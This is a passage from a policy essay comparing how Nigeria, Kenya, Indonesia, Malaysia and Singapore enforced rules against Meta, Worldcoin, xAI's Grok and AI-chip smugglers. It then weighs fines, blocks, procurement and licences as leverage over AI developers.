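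The Guardian Nigeria's *Tribunal upholds FCCPC's $220m fine against Facebook, WhatsApp* reports that the investigation took 38 months and that the country's data regulator, the NDPC, took part. Meta appealed, and in April 2025 a tribunal sided with the FCCPC on nearly all the contested issues (FCCPC, 2025).

The tribunal also awarded the regulator $35,000 for the cost of the investigation, according to ITEdgeNews' *Nigerian tribunal upholds $220m fine against Meta over data privacy*. That is about $920 a month, which can hardly have covered salaries. But even if the true cost was a hundred times higher, it was less than 2% of the penalty. However, the announcement reports only a ruling, and the case of Georgia's tax authority shows that there can be a large gap between a ruling and payment.

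The NDPC also brought its own case against Meta, which went worse. A civil-society group had complained that Meta used people's behaviour on Facebook and Instagram to target advertisements without their explicit consent, according to allAfrica's *$32.8 Million Fine Dispute*. The NDPC opened its investigation in September 2023, three months after Nigeria's data protection act became law. In February 2025 it fined Meta $32.8 million and issued eight directives. Among other things, these required Meta to ask for consent before this kind of advertising, assess the privacy risks, and get approval before sending Nigerians' data abroad (People of Color in Tech, 2025).

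Eight months later the NDPC gave up the fine. It signed a settlement with Meta on 30 October 2025, which a federal court approved on 3 November without publishing the terms. Premium Times based *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* on certified copies of the court papers. These contradict PPC Land's headline, *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million*, which implies that Meta paid. The settlement also dropped most of the directives, according to Tech Labari's *Nigeria Fined Meta $32 Million For Privacy Violations*.

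A data protection lawyer told Premium Times that setting aside the earlier orders left Meta's new commitments "with little additional force". That may be slightly too harsh, because a court-approved settlement is itself a court judgment. The NDPC could go back to court if Meta broke it, though without a finding that Meta had ever broken the law.

Nigeria could clearly investigate a very large company and reach a decision, but it was less able to keep the result in place once the company's lawyers contested it.

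### Kenya and Worldcoin

Worldcoin, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, pays people in cryptocurrency to have their irises scanned. In 2023 it scanned large numbers of Kenyans in public, so officials easily found out.

In August 2023 Kenya's data regulator stopped Worldcoin's data processing for 60 days and asked a court to uphold its orders, according to IAPP's *Kenya's ODPC alleges Worldcoin violations, seeks court-ordered ban* (2023). The High Court then barred Worldcoin from processing new biometric data until the court had heard the case, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023).

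On 6 September the regulator found that two companies processing the data had violated people's right to privacy. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, writes that Worldcoin ignored the finding. The data was on Amazon's servers in South Africa, where the Kenyan regulator had no power to seize it.

The Katiba Institute, a non-governmental Kenyan group that litigates on constitutional rights, brought the case that finally succeeded. It asked the High Court to review the collection and won on 5 May 2025. The court ordered Worldcoin to delete all the biometric data within seven days under the regulator's supervision, according to the law firm Michalsons. The regulator has since said that Worldcoin has erased every scan from 2023, as RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' biometric data after court ruling* reports.

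Kenya could stop the scanning within weeks because Worldcoin needed people and machines in Kenya to do it. Getting a deletion order for data stored abroad took another 21 months. A chatbot developer usually has no staff or equipment in the country, so acting against it would be more like seeking the deletion order than stopping the scanning.

The deletion is also hard to verify. An official can watch an engineer erase a set of files but can't rule out a copy on another server. The same would be true if a court ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model.

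### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent, many of which appeared on the social network X. Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January and Malaysia followed that weekend (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that they were the first countries to block Grok. The Philippines also blocked it.

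Officials hardly needed to investigate because the images were already public. A regulator can block a site by ordering local internet providers to stop connecting customers to it, which doesn't require the developer's cooperation. Some users will get round the block with software that routes their traffic through another country, but most won't bother if other chatbots are available.

X Corp, which runs the social network, soon made promises. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that all three countries had restored access by 26 January. However, the Indonesian ministry dated its decision 1 February, according to Werner's *Indonesia Restores Grok Access Under Strict Oversight After X Commits to Compliance* (2026), so the Indonesian block lasted about three weeks.

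Indonesia made restored access to Grok conditional. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) quotes the company's written commitment to "concrete steps for service improvement and prevention of misuse", and the ministry threatened to suspend access again if it found violations. xAI told the Philippines that it would exclude pornographic content from the local version, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*.

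These governments had the capacity to block a website. Checking whether the company kept its promise is a different but manageable task. A few officials could send Grok several hundred requests for such images in Indonesian and Malay and count how many it fulfils, as in the Swahili scam test. They would need a legal exemption, because producing such images is a crime in many countries, even for a test.

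The blocks also came faster than the European Union's response. The EU has far more staff and can impose much larger fines, but it opened its investigation into Grok in late January, when Malaysia was already lifting its block. However, xAI was facing complaints from regulators in many countries at once and probably had to change Grok anyway, so it is hard to know how much the company would have conceded to Indonesia and Malaysia alone.

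### Malaysia's permit for AI chips

Malaysia is one of the few developing countries that host enough computing to matter to a frontier AI treaty. Its data centres have a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, and people in the industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Much of that capacity is for ordinary computing, but a tenth of the Chinese half, or 70 MW, could power about 50,000 H100s, more than the 32,000 needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

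The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and suspects that smugglers send them through Southeast Asia. On 14 July 2025, after reports that Washington planned to curb shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. The rule took effect immediately, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025).

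It could do so because parliament had already passed the necessary law. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) cites a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which covers goods not on the official control list if the exporter has reason to suspect misuse. The exporter emails a form to a secretariat in the ministry at least 30 days before the shipment, and the secretariat replies by email to say whether the exporter needs a permit, according to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller*. Many low-capacity states could run a system like this if their trade law has a similar clause.

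Smugglers don't notify the ministry, so enforcing the rule depends on customs officers finding their shipments. On 5 June 2026, officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about US$12.9 million). The paperwork described them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline gives the value in Singapore dollars.

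On 15 October officers found another 30 servers there, worth $12.2 million, this time labelled as electrical parts. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs believes one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts. In both cases officers called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment. They said only that the destination was in Asia.

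The October servers cost about $410,000 each, compared with $180,000 in June, so they probably held newer chips or more of them. If all 102 servers each held eight chips as fast as an H100, they could have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a year. A customs officer who opens the right box can therefore stop a significant amount of computing power from getting through, without knowing anything about AI models.

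These seizures show that Malaysia has good capacity at the airport. It also helped that the offence is simple. An undeclared export without a permit is illegal whatever the chips are for, so prosecutors don't have to prove where the chips were going or what anyone meant to train on them.

### The Megaspeed affair

Malaysia had much less success with chips that had entered legally. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought NVIDIA chips and placed some of them in Malaysian data centres through a local unit, Speedmatrix. American investigators suspected that Megaspeed was helping Chinese customers evade the export controls, but the company denies this.

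In November 2026 the affair became a scandal in Washington, and Malaysian officials had to say what they were doing about it:

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Trade minister | Speedmatrix is not under investigation, because there is no credible evidence or formal foreign request |
| 12 November | Trade minister | There are no plans to investigate, and it isn't clear which law would apply |
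| 13 November | Trade ministry | It never cleared Speedmatrix and is checking with Customs whether its chips have left the country |
| 14 November | Home minister | Police have been investigating alleged chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025 |
| 19 November | Deputy trade minister | Malaysia will review re-exports under its own law |

These statements could be consistent, since the police may have been investigating other companies. But The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) shows that the trade ministry leads the task force on such cases. The task force also includes the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator, Customs and the police. After 19 months, with six bodies involved, the home minister could report only that the matter was very complex.

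The trade minister's remark suggests that the main gap is in Malaysian law. If Speedmatrix bought the chips for its own use in Malaysia, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Nobody needs a permit to bring AI chips into Malaysia (AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026)), and Teoh adds that data centres don't have to disclose their end users.

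Malaysia has recorded legal chip exports since July 2025 but has no complete record of imports, so it can't account for its chips as a nuclear authority accounts for uranium. If a company secretly ships out 1,000 chips, no official record will show that they are missing. The government is considering a law that would require anyone planning a data centre to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips. With that information, a team visiting two sites a week could check all 117 approved projects in a little over a year.

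Singapore has one of the world's most capable administrations, yet it struggled to investigate the same company, Megaspeed. In 2025 American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected one of the company's sites and interviewed one of its senior figures. Singapore's police found no offence at that stage, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore complained that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the Americans, Teoh reports. Singapore has had more success elsewhere. In November it charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

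The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, about two years after it began investigating the company. The next day, Singapore's prime minister said that his country's own investigation would continue (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). A weaker state that has to wait for evidence from abroad would probably need longer than the United States did.

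### How capable was each government?

These ratings are judgements based on how each case went:

| Case | How officials learned of it | Result | Capacity for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's competition regulator and Meta | A published privacy policy | Tribunal upheld $220 million | Good but slow |
| Nigeria's data regulator and Meta | A petition | Regulator gave up $32.8 million | Good at investigating, weak at defending the result |
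| Kenya and Worldcoin | Scanning in public | Scans deleted, according to the regulator | Moderate, with essential help from a civil-society group and the courts |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok | Images in public | Written promises within about three weeks | High for blocking, unproven for checking the promises |
| Malaysia and the airport shipments | Inspections | 102 servers seized | Good |
| Malaysia and Speedmatrix | American allegations | Review still open | Weak, mainly for lack of legal powers and records |

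Malaysia's three cases have different ratings, although it had the same government throughout, because the tasks and the applicable law differed. In the Speedmatrix case, more engineers would have helped little because the ministry had no legal right to ask who was using the chips.

### What a government can use against a company

A government can force a company to pay a fine only if it can reach the company's assets or money owed to it. Meta keeps most of its money outside Nigeria, but if it refused to pay, a court could order the Nigerian businesses that advertise on Facebook to pay the state what they owe Meta. A government would have no similar leverage over an AI developer whose customers pay by foreign credit card, unless it could persuade banks to stop the payments.

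A government can block a service even if its developer has no assets in the country, and the developer can't prevent it. Blocking works best against a product that people can replace. Indonesians who lost Grok could switch to another chatbot within a minute, but Meta knows that blocking WhatsApp in Nigeria would cut traders off from their customers. Blocking also doesn't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

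Public procurement is the most neglected of these tools. A government that buys 50,000 chatbot accounts for its staff at $20 a month, for example, spends $12 million a year, and its contract can require the developer to forward its safety reports, announce major changes and report serious incidents. This needs no new law, and the government can stop paying if the developer doesn't comply. The approach fits Leicht's advice to govern deployment. But it covers only what the government buys, so a developer could comply for the official version and not for the free one.

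Licences work best before a data centre opens. Some of Malaysia's 117 approved projects are still under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government could make chip disclosure a condition for connecting these projects to the grid.

Court orders are slow, as they were in Kenya, but citizens can ask for them when a ministry is too timid or too friendly with the company to act. They are also harder for a minister to trade away in private. Courts need evidence that both sides can examine, so they are much better suited to cases about privacy policies than to cases about an AI model's secret abilities.

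Governments can also act together. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which have about 430 million people between them, all blocked Grok in the same month, though without any formal agreement. Joint action matters most when a company is thinking about leaving a market.

### When a company would rather leave

A company that cares only about money will leave a country, or ignore its orders and accept a block, if

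cost of complying > profit from staying

Meta threatened to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria after losing its appeal, according to People of Color in Tech. By then, three Nigerian regulators had fined it a total of about $290 million, and Meta had claimed that the $220 million penalty alone could threaten its ability to operate there, according to Techpoint Africa.

Meta stayed in Nigeria, which suggests that its threat to leave was mostly bargaining. If investors want a return of 10% a year, the $290 million in fines equals the value today of a steady profit of $29 million a year. The data regulator's case concerned about 60 million users, so leaving would have made sense only if it really cancelled the fines and Meta expected to make less than about 48 cents a year in profit from each user. Nigerians are poor and advertisers pay little to reach them, but 48 cents per user is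 still very little.

The directives may have worried Meta more than the fines. Meta would pay a fine once, but a rule against targeted advertising without consent would reduce its profits every year, and other African regulators might copy the rule. This could explain why a settlement that cancelled a $32.8 million fine also removed most of the directives.

For an AI developer in a smaller market, the numbers are less favourable to the government. Suppose a developer has 200,000 subscribers in a country, who each pay $10 a month, and keeps a fifth of that as profit. It earns $4.8 million a year there. The costs below are assumptions:

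| Duty | Yearly cost to the developer | Share of its local profit |
|---|---|---|
| Forward existing safety reports | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Keep a local representative | $150,000 | 3% |
| Build and maintain safeguards in local languages | $2 million | 42% |
| Delay one worldwide release by a week | $20 million | 417% |

The developer would accept the duties in the first two rows and probably argue about the safeguards. It would never delay a worldwide release for this country, but the government could ask for a week's delay in its own market. That would cost the developer at most about $92,000 in lost profit, and less in practice because subscribers could keep using the previous model. A week would give the government enough time to read a foreign assessment and rerun a few hundred prompts.

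Ten countries of the same size would be worth $48 million a year to the developer. If they jointly demanded a week's delay worldwide, the $20 million cost of complying would be less than the cost of losing all ten. The demand would work only if the developer believed all ten would block it, and each government would be tempted to leave the blocking to the others so its own citizens could keep the service.

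A developer with no staff or assets in a small state can ignore that state's demands and keep selling there. Before the state sends a demand that the developer might not want to meet, it should therefore be ready to block the service.

A data centre operator can't move a finished building, but it can ship the chips out or build its next site in another country. According to Teoh, data centres made up 43.9% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, which gives the country's trade minister a strong reason not to scrutinise their tenants too closely.

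### Pressure from the company's home government

Even if a company is willing to comply and the market is worth the cost, its home government can still intervene. This is a separate limit, because raising the fine or joining with neighbouring states may only make that government angrier.

In June 2025 Canada, a rich country with a capable tax authority, was about to collect a new 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it the day before the first payments were due. Canada's administrative capacity and the companies' willingness to pay did not affect the outcome.

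A poorer country can lose more from US tariffs than it could gain from a fine. If it sells $2 billion of goods a year to the United States, an extra 5% tariff could cost up to $100 million a year, three times the fine that Nigeria's data regulator gave up.

The home government can also cut off access to the product, as the United States did in June 2026 with its order against Anthropic's models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that the order came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries. It recommends that countries look for a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. This is sensible advice for Malaysia, which tests and packages many of the world's chips, but most low-capacity states have no such position available to them.

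In the chip cases, by contrast, the United States pressed Malaysia to enforce more. On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

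The new rule also covers rented chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for each chip is

trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100's total processing performance is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, which draw roughly 1 MW and could perform close to 10^25 FLOP in a year. An electricity company would barely notice a site that size, so the US government is relying on operators to know their customers.

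Even before the rule appeared, the threat of it had an effect that no Malaysian penalty could have had. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. YTL Power, whose data centre arm is one of NVIDIA's partners, lost 5.5 billion ringgit in market value within a week, about a hundred times the value of either airport seizure.

Malaysia does not legally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its trade minister told data centre operators to follow the American rules and promised to notify all 117 projects once Washington had explained them, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted to see shipping documents before accusing anyone of re-exporting chips. His deputy told parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review, Alhadjri and Zain report in *Malaysia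 to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). A state in this position relies on another country's rules and threat of enforcement, but has to investigate possible violations itself.

Malaysia could not count on the same American support for a safety rule. The United States wants to keep chips from China, which is a different aim from checking what American companies train. Most of Malaysia's data centres are in the state of Johor. If Malaysia asked an American developer there for its training records, the US government might well side with the developer.

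### Complaints reveal harm, not hidden abilities

In all of these cases, the evidence was visible without anyone having to discover what a model could do. WhatsApp's users received the new privacy policy, Kenyans saw the scanning machines, the victims of Grok could look at the images, and the smuggled servers were physical objects.

A ministry needed a few screenshots to justify blocking Grok. Blocking a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be harder to justify, because the ministry would have no complaints to cite and would need a specialist test. It also couldn't publish the most important evidence, because that evidence would show how to misuse the model. If the developer challenged the decision in court, it would accuse the government of acting on secret grounds, and the judge would need a closed hearing and their own expert to decide who was right.

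These cases are encouraging for enforcement against fraud, privacy violations and abusive images, but they offer little evidence about the dangers that most frontier AI laws address. A low-capacity state could still use the same tools against a hidden danger if someone else found it. If two foreign institutes reported that a model was unsafe, Indonesia could block it as quickly as it blocked Grok, provided its law accepted a foreign assessment as sufficient grounds.

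### The cases nobody reports

A collection of known cases makes governments look more effective than they are, because newspapers report it when a government fines Meta but seldom when a ministry never opens a complaint. Three of the UN's 193 members blocked Grok in January. Some of the other 190 thought a block would be wrong or unnecessary, and some could not have imposed one, but nobody has counted how many are in each group.

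Failed enforcement can also look successful for a while. Premium Times obtained court papers showing that Nigeria's data regulator privately gave up the fine it had announced. PPC Land's headline alone would suggest that the regulator had won $32.8 million.

The same problem is worse with smuggling, where officials can count only the attempts they discover. Malaysian customs knows of five attempts by one syndicate. If officers catch nine shipments in ten, the syndicate has probably made about six attempts, but if they catch one in ten, it has made about fifty, and most of the servers have reached their destination.

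For a fairer test, researchers could choose an event that affected many countries at once, such as the Grok images, and send all 193 governments the same questions about what they did in the following month. They would record which governments had the legal power to act, which tried, and which got an answer from the company. They would also treat a ministry's failure to reply to the survey as data.
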